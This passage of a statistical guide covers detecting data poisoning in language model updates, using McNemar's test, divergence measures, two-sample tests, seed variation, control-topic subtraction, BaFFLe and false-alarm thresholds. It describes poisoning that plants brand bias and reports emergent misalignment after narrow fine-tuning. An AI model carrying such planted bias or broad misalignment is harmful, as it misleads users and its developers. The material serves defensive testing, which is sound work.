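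If the null hypothesis is true, this number approximately follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, which exceeds 17.8 about once in 40,000 cases. The tester can also calculate the probability exactly by treating the 44 flips as tosses of a fair coin. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 36 to 8, in either direction, is 0.000025.

Pairing the answers makes the test considerably more sensitive. A test that treated the two sets of 200 answers as unrelated would give a p-value of about 0.005, about 200 times the paired test's. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) apply McNemar's test to models compressed to make them cheaper to run. In one case, accuracy fell by only 0.79 points over several benchmarks, with a p-value of 0.000017. They calculate that with an accuracy of about 50% and flips on 10% of questions, ignoring the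 pairing overstates the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2.

Two of their choices do not carry over well to poisoning. They use a one-sided test because they only want to know whether a model got worse. An attacker might want to promote a company or to damage it, so a two-sided test is safer. They also recommend dropping questions whose answers are unlikely to flip, because these add computation but no information. One such filter cut a large benchmark by almost half while keeping most of the flips. In a poisoning test, though, a prompt that every clean version answers the same way may be the one whose answer an attack changes.

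The p-value in the running example establishes that the updated model is more favourable than the reference model on prompts like these, but it doesn't measure the size of the difference. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the shift runs from 8 to 20 points, so the true shift could be much smaller than the estimated 14.

Ordinary retraining can also cause real shifts, and McNemar's test would detect those just as readily, so the result does not establish that anyone poisoned the data. The tester has to compare this topic with others to correct for drift. The p-value of 0.000025 was calculated on the assumption that flips in both directions are equally likely, so it is not the probability that the model is clean.

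The calculation also assumes that the prompts are independent. If the 200 prompts were 20 questions in ten wordings each, one changed opinion could cause ten flips at once, and the p-value would be far too small. The tester could instead average each question's scores over its ten wordings and compare the averages before and after the update, so that each question counts once.

### Errors of the scoring model

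All of this takes the scores at face value, but a scoring model makes mistakes. Its sensitivity is the share of truly favourable answers that it marks as favourable, and its specificity is the share of the other answers that it marks as not favourable. The observed rate mixes correct and mistaken marks:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

If sensitivity and specificity are the same for both models, subtracting one observed rate from the other gives

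observed shift = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true shift

The factor in brackets is Youden's J. With 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, J is 0.8, so the observed shift is a fifth smaller than the true one. An observed shift of 14 points would then mean a true shift of 17.5. Dividing by J corrects the estimate but widens the confidence interval by a factor of 1/J, and uncertainty about J widens it further.

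J can be quite high in practice. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of peer-review comments were similar, and checked it on labelled pairs. The model correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, which gives a J of 0.84. Judging whether an answer favours a company is a different task, so a tester would need to measure J again on answers from the test.

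Scoring errors that are equally common for both models shrink a shift but can't create one on average, whereas unequal error rates can. Suppose 40% of answers are truly favourable in both models, and the scorer is right 90% of the time on both favourable and neutral answers from the reference model. The measured favourable rate will be 42%. Now suppose the update makes the model more polite, so the scorer mistakes more neutral answers for praise and its specificity falls to 80%. The measured rate for the updated model will be 48%, a shift of 6 points although no opinion has changed. McNemar's test doesn't protect against this, because the false flips mostly go in one direction.

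This happens with real models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had language models grade exam answers from two other models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. On mathematics, the two models' true accuracies differed by 0.3 points, but the raw grades from one judge, Mistral Large, showed a 4.6-point difference in the opposite direction. That judge's J was 0.40 for Gemma's answers and 0.52 for Qwen's. On biology, the values were 0.09 and 0.38, so the judge barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones.

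Correcting both models with the same J can make the comparison worse when their true J values differ. In Fiedler's study, one such correction gave a confident result in the wrong direction. Two versions of the same model probably write more alike than Gemma and Qwen do, so their errors should usually be closer, but an update that changes the model's style could still make those errors differ.

The remedy is to have people label a sample of answers from each model and to estimate the scorer's sensitivity and specificity separately for each model. When there are few flips, people can also read them all. The running example has 44 flipped pairs of answers, which one person could read in an afternoon. Reading them shows how many flips are genuine, but not how many the scorer missed.

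The number of flips is a rough check on the scorer. If a 90% accurate scorer made independent mistakes on the two answers to each prompt, it would cause about 18 false flips in each direction on 200 prompts, even if no opinion had changed. The running example has only 8 flips away from favourable, so the scorer must be more than 90% accurate or tend to make the same mistake on both answers.

### Jensen-Shannon divergence

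A data update can raise the probability of one brand as the next token while another brand remains the most likely. The model's answers would then stay the same under greedy decoding, but Jensen-Shannon divergence would still register the shift because it measures the change in the probabilities directly.

Suppose both models read "The most reliable printers come from", and only three tokens can follow. The update moves half of HP's probability to Epson:

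| Next token | Reference model | Updated model | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| HP | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Epson | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.375 |
| Canon | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The calculation begins with the midpoint, the average of the two probabilities for each token. The next step is to measure how far each model is from the midpoint, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For each token, this takes the logarithm of the model's probability divided by the midpoint, multiplies it by the model's probability, and adds up the results. With logarithms to base 2, the reference model gives

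0.50 × log₂(0.50 / 0.375) + 0.25 × log₂(0.25 / 0.375) + 0.25 × log₂(0.25 / 0.25) ≈ 0.208 − 0.146 + 0 ≈ 0.061

The updated model gives the same terms in a different order, so its result is also 0.061. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the average of the two results, 0.061. It is 0 when the models agree exactly and 1 when they have no possible token in common. Comparing both models with the midpoint avoids division by zero when one model gives a token zero probability.

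The two models must read the same text at every position in a full answer. If each continued its own answer, they would soon be predicting the next word of different sentences. In Localize-and-Detect, Sun and colleagues had the base model write up to 64 tokens after each prompt. They gave this text to both models, calculated the divergence at every position, and averaged it over all positions and prompts of a task.

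The tester therefore needs next-token probabilities, but not all of them. Sun and colleagues ranked 141 tasks by divergence and checked whether the poisoned task was among the top three. With complete probabilities it was, for 73 of 108 poisoned models. With only the five most likely tokens, plus one value for the combined probability of all the others, the count was 76. It fell to 65 when they left out that extra value. Many commercial services do not offer even this much. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found that 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many model providers, returned any token probabilities. (An endpoint is one provider's service for one model.)

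Averaging over positions can hide a small but important change. If the models in the printer example differed at only one of 64 positions, the average would be about 0.001. The shared text is also what the reference model would have written. If the poison makes the updated model open with a different sentence, the comparison detects the change at the first unusual word but misses the rest of what the updated model would have written.

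The more basic limitation is that divergence measures the size of a change but not its direction. Moving the same amount of probability from Epson to HP, or between "reliable" and "dependable", would also give 0.061. Harmless training produces high values too, so a high value isn't evidence of harm. In 96 of the 108 poisoned models, the task with the highest divergence was one of two unpoisoned tasks.

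A tester who has the probabilities can find the direction of the change by comparing them for particular words. In the example, Epson's probability has doubled and HP's has halved. Tjuatja and Neubig (2025), in *BEHAVIORBOX*, make this kind of signed comparison on a large scale. They record the probability that each of two models gives to every word in the same texts, then search for groups of similar words that one model predicts better. They found differences in particular formatting and sentence structures between models that predicted the texts about equally well on average.

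### Two-sample tests on whole answers

When a service returns only text, a tester can still ask whether two sets of answers come from the same distribution. Statisticians call this a two-sample test. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed one to check whether companies that serve open-weight models have altered them. Their test uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares how alike the answers are within each group and between the groups:

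MMD = average similarity within reference answers + average similarity within updated answers − 2 × average similarity between the groups

The preferred measure of similarity counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. Suppose two answers from the same model match at 12 of 50 positions on average, but answers from different models match at only 9. The MMD is then 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. To see whether chance could produce this result, the tester shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and recalculates the MMD each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give an MMD of 6 or more, the tester treats the difference as statistically significant.

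The test had a median power of 77.4% with 25 prompts and an average of ten 50-token answers per prompt from each model. Power is the share of real changes that a test detects, and the changes here were watermarking (altering word choices so that software can later recognise the text) and quantisation (storing a model's parameters less precisely). The test flagged 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models.

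This test would not work on the running example as it stands, because one answer per prompt leaves no pairs within a group to compare. Each model would have to answer every prompt at least twice. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test that needs only one answer per prompt from the model under test, but several from the reference model. It scores all the answers and ranks the tested model's answer among the reference model's. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely.

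*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found the MMD test less effective. Its power stayed below 20% for smaller models after quantisation, and differences in the software running the same model could cause false results. Newer tests detect smaller changes with far fewer tokens. Researchers usually compare them by AUC, which is 0.5 for a test no better than guessing and 1 for a test that perfectly separates changed from unchanged models.

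In their study of log probabilities, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues prompted each model ten times with the single letter "x", recorded the probabilities for the first output token, and compared the averages. This method achieved an AUC of 0.915 on 290 slightly altered models, compared with 0.670 for the MMD test. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly monitoring for a year would cost $0.14 instead of $146. The method could often detect a single step of fine-tuning, though all the methods they compared had trouble with LoRA.

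A later method by some of the same researchers does not need token probabilities (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*). It uses prompts for which two possible first tokens are almost equally likely, because even a tiny change to the model can break the tie. Five such prompts with three answers each gave an AUC of 0.9, against 0.61 for the MMD test at similar cost. The researchers monitored 53 commercial endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes at 8. In one case, the provider's public changelog confirmed that it had replaced a Mistral model with a different one.

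A very sensitive test is less useful when harmless settings also change the answers. *API-TAIL* (2026) examines providers that secretly send 10% of requests to a cheaper model. Honest providers also differ in their sampling settings and system prompts, so the paper sets every test's threshold high enough to tolerate those differences. At those thresholds, the MMD and rank-based tests detected none of the substitutions with 200 requests. The paper's own test first adjusts for changes that affect all the answers together, then counts the answers that still look unusual. It detected 33% to 100% of cases for the main substitute models, depending on the model and the type of request, and falsely flagged honest endpoints at most 6.9% of the time. However, it needs a local copy of the advertised model.

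For a poisoning test, the bigger problem is that these methods detect whether a model has changed, which a developer who has just updated it already knows. The letter "x" can reveal fine-tuning because training on almost anything alters the probabilities everywhere, which is also why it can't reveal what the new data was about. Gao and colleagues saw a similar effect when they fine-tuned a model on programming code. After one pass over the data, their test detected the change more than half the time, even though all its prompts asked for continuations of Wikipedia text.

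Two-sample tests are more useful to outsiders, who may not know when a commercial model changed and can use a cheap test to decide when to run the full set of prompts. A developer can also calculate the MMD for each topic to see where it is largest. Like Jensen-Shannon divergence, the MMD doesn't show whether the answers became more favourable, less favourable or just longer, so someone still has to read or score them.

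Another option is to run the two-sample test on scores instead of text. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, score each answer for one behaviour, such as toxicity, and compare the two models' score distributions. Their test works like a series of bets. A small neural network learns from earlier answers how the scores differ and bets on the next batch. If the distributions are the same, the bets should not make money on average. The test raises an alarm when the starting stake has grown twentyfold, which happens in at most 5% of cases without a real change, even if the tester checks after every batch. The tester can therefore stop early when the difference is large.

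Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three models to undo their safety training and saved ten versions of each during training. For Llama 3, the test detected almost 80% of changes even in the versions closest to the original, using at most 2,000 prompts. It needed fewer prompts for versions that had changed more. False alarms stayed below 5% when they compared each original model with itself. The test doesn't show the direction of a change, but the average scores show whether the answers became more or less toxic. A tester could use the same method with scores for how favourable the answers are to a company.

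## Telling a targeted shift from general drift

In the running example, the answers about one company became 14 points more favourable after an update, and McNemar's test all but ruled out random flips as the cause. A developer who concluded from this that the data had been poisoned could easily be wrong, because answers also change for innocent reasons. Training has a random element, so two runs on the same data produce different models. An update can change the tone or length of answers on every topic, or make the model refuse more often. The new text may contain real news about the company. Training on a narrow batch of data can also change behaviour on subjects the batch never mentions.

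### Random variation between training runs

Each training run uses a random seed, a number that determines random choices such as the order of the examples. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a 36-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the seed. On 1,000 Greek questions, the three models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The 7.7-point gap between the best and worst runs was larger than any effect of data or training method the researchers had been trying to explain, and it invalidated five conclusions they had already written down.

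The variation was also uneven across behaviours, which matters more for a poisoning test. The weak run scored 35.6 on logic questions, while the other two scored 54.0 and 56.2. In one comparison, changing the seed cut the share of true statements that the model labelled true from 84.7% to 17.3%, because it answered "unknown" instead. A tester comparing these two models would have seen a 67-point shift on one kind of question even though the data had not changed. Other behaviour hardly changed. The median length of the reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words, and all three models reasoned in Greek.

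Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that, with only three runs, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 2.3 to 27.7 points. Measurements on large models are rare because of the cost, as *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) points out, so most of the others come from smaller models. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, an older language model, with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. The standard deviation of the score ranged from 0.07 points on one task to 18.22 on another, where some runs had probably failed to learn the task. Individual answers can change even when the score barely does. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.24 points, but two models with different seeds disagreed on about 5% of the questions. *ufakzeka-1* (2026), which describes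 a Turkish model with 151 million parameters, reports that seeds made as much difference as training recipes. On a test of whether the model resists a wrong number stated by the user, three seeds gave between 21 and 29 correct answers out of 36.

Pretraining looks steadier, at least on average. *PolyPythias* (2025) compares ten pretraining runs at each of five model sizes and describes language modelling as largely stable, with some exceptions. *Straight to Zero* (2025) reports that validation loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts held-out text, barely varied over five runs of a 111-million-parameter model, except at the highest learning rates. But neither a stable loss nor a stable average benchmark score guarantees stable answers on each topic.

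*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports a small experiment that is the closest thing to a set of clean updates. The researchers took a 1.6-billion-parameter model that had completed 90% of its training and finished the training three times, each time on a separate portion of the same kind of text. The three resulting models averaged 55.7, 55.5 and 55.6 over ten benchmarks. Scores on single benchmarks varied more, and those on CSQA, a test of everyday knowledge, ranged from 63.1 to 64.8. These differences are small, but each benchmark covers many subjects, and answers about a single company could vary much more.

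A tester can see training variation only by comparing separately trained models. Giving one finished model the same prompts twice shows only how much that model's answers vary. Training variation adds to this, and the variation in answers can itself be considerable. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that decisions to refuse or comply flipped at a mean rate of 7.8% at temperature 0, the least random setting, and 19.4% at temperature 1.

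A substitute that needs less compute may be to use checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, trained 20 models with a billion parameters each, varying the starting parameters in ten and the order of the data in the other ten. Benchmarks whose scores varied a lot between these runs also tended to vary a lot between the last checkpoints of a single run (R² of 0.82 for starting parameters and 0.86 for data order, where 1 would be a perfect relationship). A developer could therefore run the test prompts on the last few checkpoints to learn which topics are unstable. This ranks topics by stability more than it gives an exact error bar for each, and nobody seems to have tested the method on opinions about companies.

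### Changes in style and side effects of narrow training

A change in a model's style can look like a change in its knowledge or opinions. In all 12 models that Kirouane and Petrocheilos fine-tuned, scores on commonsense questions fell by about 3 points, which looked like forgetting. When they asked the same questions in a format that constrained the answer, scores rose by 1.7 points instead. The models had kept the knowledge but expressed it differently in long answers. In the running example, an update might make the model more cautious, so that it answers "it depends on your needs" where it used to recommend a printer. Its score for favourable answers would then fall, although its opinion of the printer had not changed.

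Changes in style often affect some topics more than others. After the same fine-tuning, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b failed to put its answer in the requested format on 35% of mathematics questions, 77% of logic questions and 83% of commonsense questions. The researchers attribute the difference to the short numerical answers in mathematics, which are hard to format incorrectly.

Narrow training also affects performance on unrelated subjects, like the fall in Abstract Algebra scores after Tian and Rizoiu's training on capital cities. It often weakens safety behaviour too. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that fine-tuning made models substantially more harmful in every case tested. One small Llama model trained on Dolly, a general-purpose collection of instructions and responses, ended with a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82 depending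 on the random seed. Nobody had attacked the model, so the rise came from the training itself. Side effects like these help explain why the poisoned task in Localize-and-Detect often ranked below ordinary ones.

### Subtracting the shift of the control topics

The usual first correction is to subtract whatever happened to topics that an attack should not have touched:

excess shift = shift on the topic − average shift on the control topics

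Statisticians call this difference in differences. Economists use it to estimate the effect of a new law, by comparing the change in a region that adopted the law with the change in a region that did not. In the running example, suppose the control topics became 6 points more favourable on average:

| | Last release | Updated model | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company under test | 40% | 54% | 14 points |
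| Average of control topics | 45% | 51% | 6 points |
| **Excess shift** | | | **8 points** |

The update seems to have made the model more positive about companies in general, and 8 points remain to be explained.

The calculation assumes that, without an attack, the topic would have shifted as much as the control topics did on average. Economists call this the parallel trends assumption. The tester can't check it directly for the update under test, because that would require knowing what the model would have output without the poison. Choosing controls that resemble the topic makes the assumption more plausible. The tester can also check it on past clean updates, where the excess shift should average about zero.

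The assumption can fail because of arithmetic alone. Suppose an update multiplies the odds of a favourable answer by 1.5 on every topic. A company that started at 50% has odds of 1 to 1, which become 1.5 to 1, or 60%. A control topic that started at 90% has odds of 9 to 1, which become 13.5 to 1, or about 93%. The company shows an excess shift of about 7 points, although the update treated both topics alike, because the control had less room to rise. Choosing controls with similar starting rates largely avoids this problem. The tester can also subtract changes in the logarithm of the odds instead of changes in percentage, because multiplying the odds by the same factor always changes their logarithm by the same amount.

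Uneven changes in style are harder to correct for. If the controls were mathematics questions and the tested topic was commonsense, the formatting failures in Gpt-OSS-20B would have left an excess shift of dozens of points. Recording answer length, formatting failures and refusals for each topic at least lets the tester see when this is happening.

### Comparing the excess with past clean updates

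An excess of 8 points means little until the tester knows how large the excess usually is without an attack. The developer in the running example has records of ten clean updates. Suppose the excess shift for this company over those updates averaged 0 points, with a standard deviation of 4. The tester can then calculate

t = (new excess − average past excess) / (s × √(1 + 1/n))

where s is the standard deviation of the past values and n is their number. The term 1/n allows for the fact that ten updates give only an estimate of the average. Here

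t = (8 − 0) / (4 × √1.1) ≈ 8 / 4.2 ≈ 1.9

With ten past values there are 9 degrees of freedom, and the t-distribution gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.09. If the past values are roughly normally distributed, about one clean update in eleven would produce an excess at least this large in either direction, so the raw shift is unremarkable despite its p-value of 0.000025.

The p-value rises so much for three reasons. First, subtracting the controls reduces the shift from 14 points to 8. If the tester then allowed only for chance flips on the 200 prompts, which give the shift a standard error of about 3.2 points, the p-value would be about 0.01. Second, the excess varied by 4 points across past updates, which includes both chance flips and real differences between training runs. Third, ten updates give only a rough estimate of that variation, so the tester has to use the t-distribution, which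 requires a larger excess than the normal distribution would. A tester who divided 8 by 4 and used the normal distribution would get a p-value just under 0.05 and might raise an alarm.

Suppose the answers about a second company became 28 points more favourable. Subtracting the shift in the controls leaves an excess of 22 points. If the company's past excess shifts also averaged 0 with a standard deviation of 4, t is about 5.2 and the p-value is about 0.0005, before any correction for testing 50 topics at once. Ordinary variation is a poor explanation for a shift this large, but there are other possible explanations besides poisoning.

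Ten updates give an imprecise estimate of the spread. If the measured standard deviation is 4, the 95% confidence interval for the true value runs from about 2.8 to 7.3. A developer could pool the records of all 50 topics to get a more precise estimate, but this assumes all topics vary equally, and the seed experiments suggest they don't. Pooling only topics that have varied by similar amounts is a reasonable compromise.

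The past updates also have to resemble the new one. If each earlier update added a month of web text and the new one adds a year, the old spread is too small to judge the new shift against. The same applies if the developer changes the learning rate or moves to a new base model.

A single poisoned update among the supposedly clean ones can make a later attack much harder to detect. Suppose nine past excess shifts average 0 with a standard deviation of 4, but an unnoticed attack made the tenth 22 points. The standard deviation of all ten rises to 7.9 and the average to 2.2. A new attack that also produces an excess of 22 points would then have a t of about 2.4 and a p-value of about 0.04, instead of 0.0005. Plotting the past values before using them is easy and would reveal the outlier.

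### Retraining with several seeds

A developer without a long record of updates can create one by retraining. The developer trains several models with the new batch and several with an equal amount of trusted text, giving each a different seed, and compares the two groups on the suspicious topic. Kirouane and Petrocheilos give the standard formula for the number of runs in each group:

n ≥ 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ / Δ)²

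σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the difference to detect. The numbers 1.96 and 1.28 correspond to a 5% significance level and a 90% chance of detecting a real difference. With their own σ of 4.4 points, an effect of 6.3 points would have required 11 runs per group and an effect of 3.2 points about 40, neither of which they could afford.

If the answers about a company varied by 4 points between runs, confirming a difference of 8 points would take six runs per group, which is realistic only for small training jobs. Large effects take far fewer runs to confirm. Tian and Rizoiu's bushfire experiment had three runs per group, and the pattern was fairly clear despite the scatter.

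Retraining with different seeds shows whether a shift comes from the data or from chance, but not whether poison or something else in the batch caused it. Shifts caused by real news about a company or by side effects of the new data should also recur with every seed.

### BaFFLe

*BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020) judged each update against how much earlier updates had moved the model. It did this for federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model without handing over their data. In each round, a central server sends the current model to a few participants, who train it on their own data and return the changes. The server then averages these changes into a new version. A malicious participant can return changes that plant a backdoor, meaning wrong behaviour on inputs the attacker has chosen.

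BaFFLe compares each new version of a model with the previous one. The models in the study sort images into classes. For each class, BaFFLe uses a fixed set of labelled images to measure how often the model misclassifies images from that class and how often it wrongly puts other images into it. It then calculates how much each of these two error rates has changed since the previous version, which gives 20 numbers for a model with ten classes.

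The system makes the same calculation for a window of recently accepted updates. It then computes a local outlier factor, which compares the new update's distance from its nearest neighbours among the old ones with those neighbours' distances from each other. If the factor exceeds the average for recently accepted updates, the system flags the new update as suspicious. This threshold is so easily exceeded that a single participant would reject many harmless updates. BaFFLe therefore has ten randomly chosen participants make the comparison on their own private images, and the server discards the update if enough of them vote against it.

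Andreina and colleagues tested the system on CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, and FEMNIST, which has about 814,000 handwritten characters. They divided the CIFAR-10 images among 100 participants and the FEMNIST images among 3,550. The attacker tried to make the CIFAR-10 model label cars in front of striped backgrounds as birds, and the FEMNIST model mislabel an entire class. With a window of 20 past updates and five votes needed for rejection, the system caught every poisoned update in the main tests. It wrongly rejected 2.1–4.3% of clean updates on CIFAR-10 and none on FEMNIST. When the server checked updates alone, using only its own images, it wrongly rejected 11–19% of clean updates on CIFAR-10.

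The window length mattered a great deal. With only ten past updates, as in the running example, the system missed every attack on FEMNIST. With 30, it missed more attacks on CIFAR-10, up to 60% in one arrangement of the data. The researchers also tried an attacker who knew the method and adjusted the poisoned model until it looked normal on the attacker's own images. The participants and server together still caught all of these attacks, probably because the attacker could not see the images they used to test the model. But these results come from five runs with a few attacks each, and fifteen attacks without a miss would still be compatible with a true miss rate of about 18%.

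Later tests were less favourable. *CrowdGuard* (2022) reports that an attack on CIFAR-10 succeeded on 80% of the backdoor inputs despite BaFFLe. It also criticises BaFFLe for needing a period without attacks to build its record, and for assuming that a backdoor will change the model's predictions on ordinary images, a change that a careful attacker avoids. *Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis* (2025) tested BaFFLe on five datasets and found its performance unstable. It worked better on text than on images, and the attack also disturbed ordinary predictions more on text. When 40% of participants attacked continuously, BaFFLe reduced the attack success rate by about 25 percentage points on average but left it above 45%.

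Both papers propose systems that compete with BaFFLe, and both tested it in difficult conditions. CrowdGuard's comparison used a model at an early stage of training, when normal updates vary more, and Andreina and colleagues had calculated that BaFFLe's voting could tolerate only about three malicious participants in ten. But the objection about ordinary predictions seems right, because a system that never tests the attacker's chosen inputs has to rely on side effects, and a good attack has few. A differential test for topic-level poisoning is better placed if the target is among its topics, because it then measures the planted behaviour directly. If the target is missing, the test has to rely on side effects, as BaFFLe does.

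### When real news looks like an attack

Suppose the second company, with the excess of 22 points, had just won a reliability award. The new batch would contain hundreds of articles praising it, and a model that learned from them would become more favourable to this company but not to its competitors. Subtracting the controls doesn't remove any of this effect, because the news isn't about them. Comparing with past clean updates doesn't help much either, since most of them contained no such news about this company.

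None of these corrections can tell the two cases apart, because in both the model has correctly learned what the new text says about the company. The cases differ in where the text came from and whether it is true. A tester can ask the updated model why it recommends the company and look up the events it mentions, but a model can give plausible reasons that had nothing to do with the change. An attacker can also base misleading text on a real event, as with the bushfire posts.

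Testing another developer's model after an update covering the same months may help. Real news should move both models in the same direction, while poison should move only one, unless the attacker planted it on the open web. Someone has to read the new text about the topic before calling a shift an attack. A shift in the model's output about a company that was hardly in the news is more suspicious than an equally large one after a product recall.

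### When poison looks like drift

The opposite error occurs when poison also changes the control topics, because subtracting the change in the controls then removes part of the attack's effect. Suppose poison makes the answers about one company 30 points more favourable but also makes the model more enthusiastic in general, so that the controls rise by 25 points and the excess is only 5. With the spread from the running example, t is about 1.2 and the p-value about 0.26, so the test would not flag the 30-point change.

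Research on emergent misalignment suggests that this can happen. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on a narrow subject, such as computer code with security holes, starts to behave badly on many subjects. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0.0% to 40.7% and lowered its average alignment score from 98.7 to 45.2. Its score on MASK, a test of honesty, fell by much less, from 56.3% to 46.2%. A tester who suspected an attack on financial advice and used other kinds of advice as controls could have subtracted much of the damage from the measured effect.

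The subtraction would seldom remove all of it. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as broad but uneven across test questions. It also reports that the model's internal activity on a question before the narrow fine-tuning could help predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. The original model therefore seems to influence where the damage appears, so the topic with the largest excess shift may not be the one the attacker chose. A much wider spread of shifts across the control topics than after earlier updates is itself a warning sign.

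It is unclear how often targeted poisoning spreads like this. Emergent misalignment comes from training on harmful material, and training a model to mildly prefer one brand of printer should be less likely to change its behaviour elsewhere. Spillover in PoisonForge was very low, but Sun and colleagues counted only the planted items, so they would have missed a general change in tone or honesty.

A simple safeguard is to test the average shift of the controls as well as the excess. If that average had varied with a standard deviation of 3 points over ten clean updates, a rise of 25 points would give a t of about 8. The result would not identify the company the attacker wanted to promote, and a deliberate style change by the developer could also produce it. But the developer should know about any such change, and an unexplained shift of that size is reason enough to hold back the update until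 someone finds the cause.

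## Setting the alarm threshold: false positives and sample size

In the running example, the company with an excess shift of 8 points had a p-value of about 0.09, and the company with an excess of 22 points had one of about 0.0005. Each p-value describes a single test, but the tester runs 50 tests at every update. If the p-value threshold for an alarm is too high, clean updates will trigger alarms so often that people stop investigating, but setting it too low will leave real attacks undetected.

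### False alarms across many topics

With an alarm threshold of p < 0.05, each unpoisoned topic has a 5% chance of a false alarm. Testing 50 such topics produces 2.5 false alarms on average. If the topics are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. With 141 topics, the average is about 7 and the chance of at least one is 99.9%.

Sun and colleagues had the same problem with a check that doesn't use p-values. Their search for recurring phrases flagged 1 of 30 clean models when they limited it to three tasks per model, but 21 of 30 when they ran it on all 141 tasks.

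The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 50 topics, the limit becomes 0.05 / 50 = 0.001. The company with a p-value of about 0.0005 sets off the alarm, and the one with 0.09 does not. A clean update then has at most a 5% chance of producing any false alarm, regardless of how the topics are related.

Preventing false positives this way makes attacks much harder to detect when the record of clean updates is short. With ten past updates and a standard deviation of 4 points, an excess of 9.5 points gives a p-value of 0.05, but a p-value of 0.001 requires about 20 points. At that stricter threshold, an attack with a true excess of 20 points would set off the alarm only about half the time.

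Holm's method gives the same guarantee and is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/50, the next with 0.05/49 and so on, and stops at the first one that fails. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, applied it to the published MMLU scores of nine language models, which form 36 pairs. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant, including the 0.8 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. All three would have passed an uncorrected test at the 5% level. (Chandrahas had only total scores, and a paired test on the individual questions might have separated some of these models.)

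Tests that compute p-values by shuffling, such as the MMD test, also need enough shuffles. With 500 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/501, or about 0.002, so no topic could reach 0.001.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure instead limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th p-value is at most *k* × 0.05 / 50, and raises an alarm for the first *k* topics. In the running example, the result for the two companies is the same as before, since 0.0005 is below the strictest threshold, 0.001, and a p-value above 0.05 can never raise an alarm.

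Bonferroni and Benjamini-Hochberg can give different results when an attack affects several topics. Suppose five companies in one industry have p-values of 0.0005, 0.0015, 0.0027, 0.0035 and 0.0048. Bonferroni flags only the first, because its limit is 0.001 for every topic. Benjamini-Hochberg flags all five, because its limits for them are 0.001, 0.002, 0.003, 0.004 and 0.005. On an update without poison, every alarm is false, so both methods allow false alarms on about one in 20 such updates. Benjamini-Hochberg therefore seems the better choice if the tester suspects attacks on groups of related topics, and otherwise the choice matters little.

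The topics are not independent, because they share one training run and one set of control topics. If a few controls happen to fall, the excess shift rises on every topic at once. False alarms therefore tend to occur together, although their average number stays the same. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends the Romano-Wolf procedure for strongly correlated comparisons with at least 30 test items. The procedure resamples the data to estimate how the comparisons vary together, so it loses less power than Bonferroni. But Arawjo's simulations concern several models answering the same items. In a poisoning test, much of the correlation comes from the training run, which resampling the prompts would not capture. The tester would have to resample past updates, and ten are too few for that.

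Ten updates are also too few to confirm a p-value of 0.0005 directly, so the figure depends on the t-distribution being right far beyond anything the developer has observed. A cruder rule avoids this assumption. The developer records the largest excess shift on any topic at each clean update, and raises an alarm when a new update's largest shift exceeds all ten recorded values. If the new update is clean and comparable to the others, it has a 1 in 11 chance of having the largest shift, so the false-alarm rate is about 9%. This holds for any distribution of shifts and any correlation between topics. Reaching 5% takes 19 clean updates. The drawback is that a topic with stable answers has to shift as far as the most erratic one to trigger an alarm.

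### False alarms over successive releases

A developer who releases an update every month and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm at each one has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Spreading the 5% over the whole year would mean dividing it among 600 tests, with a limit of about 0.00008 for each. With the short record in the running example, a company would then need an excess of about 28 points to set off the alarm, so the company with 22 points would no longer do so.

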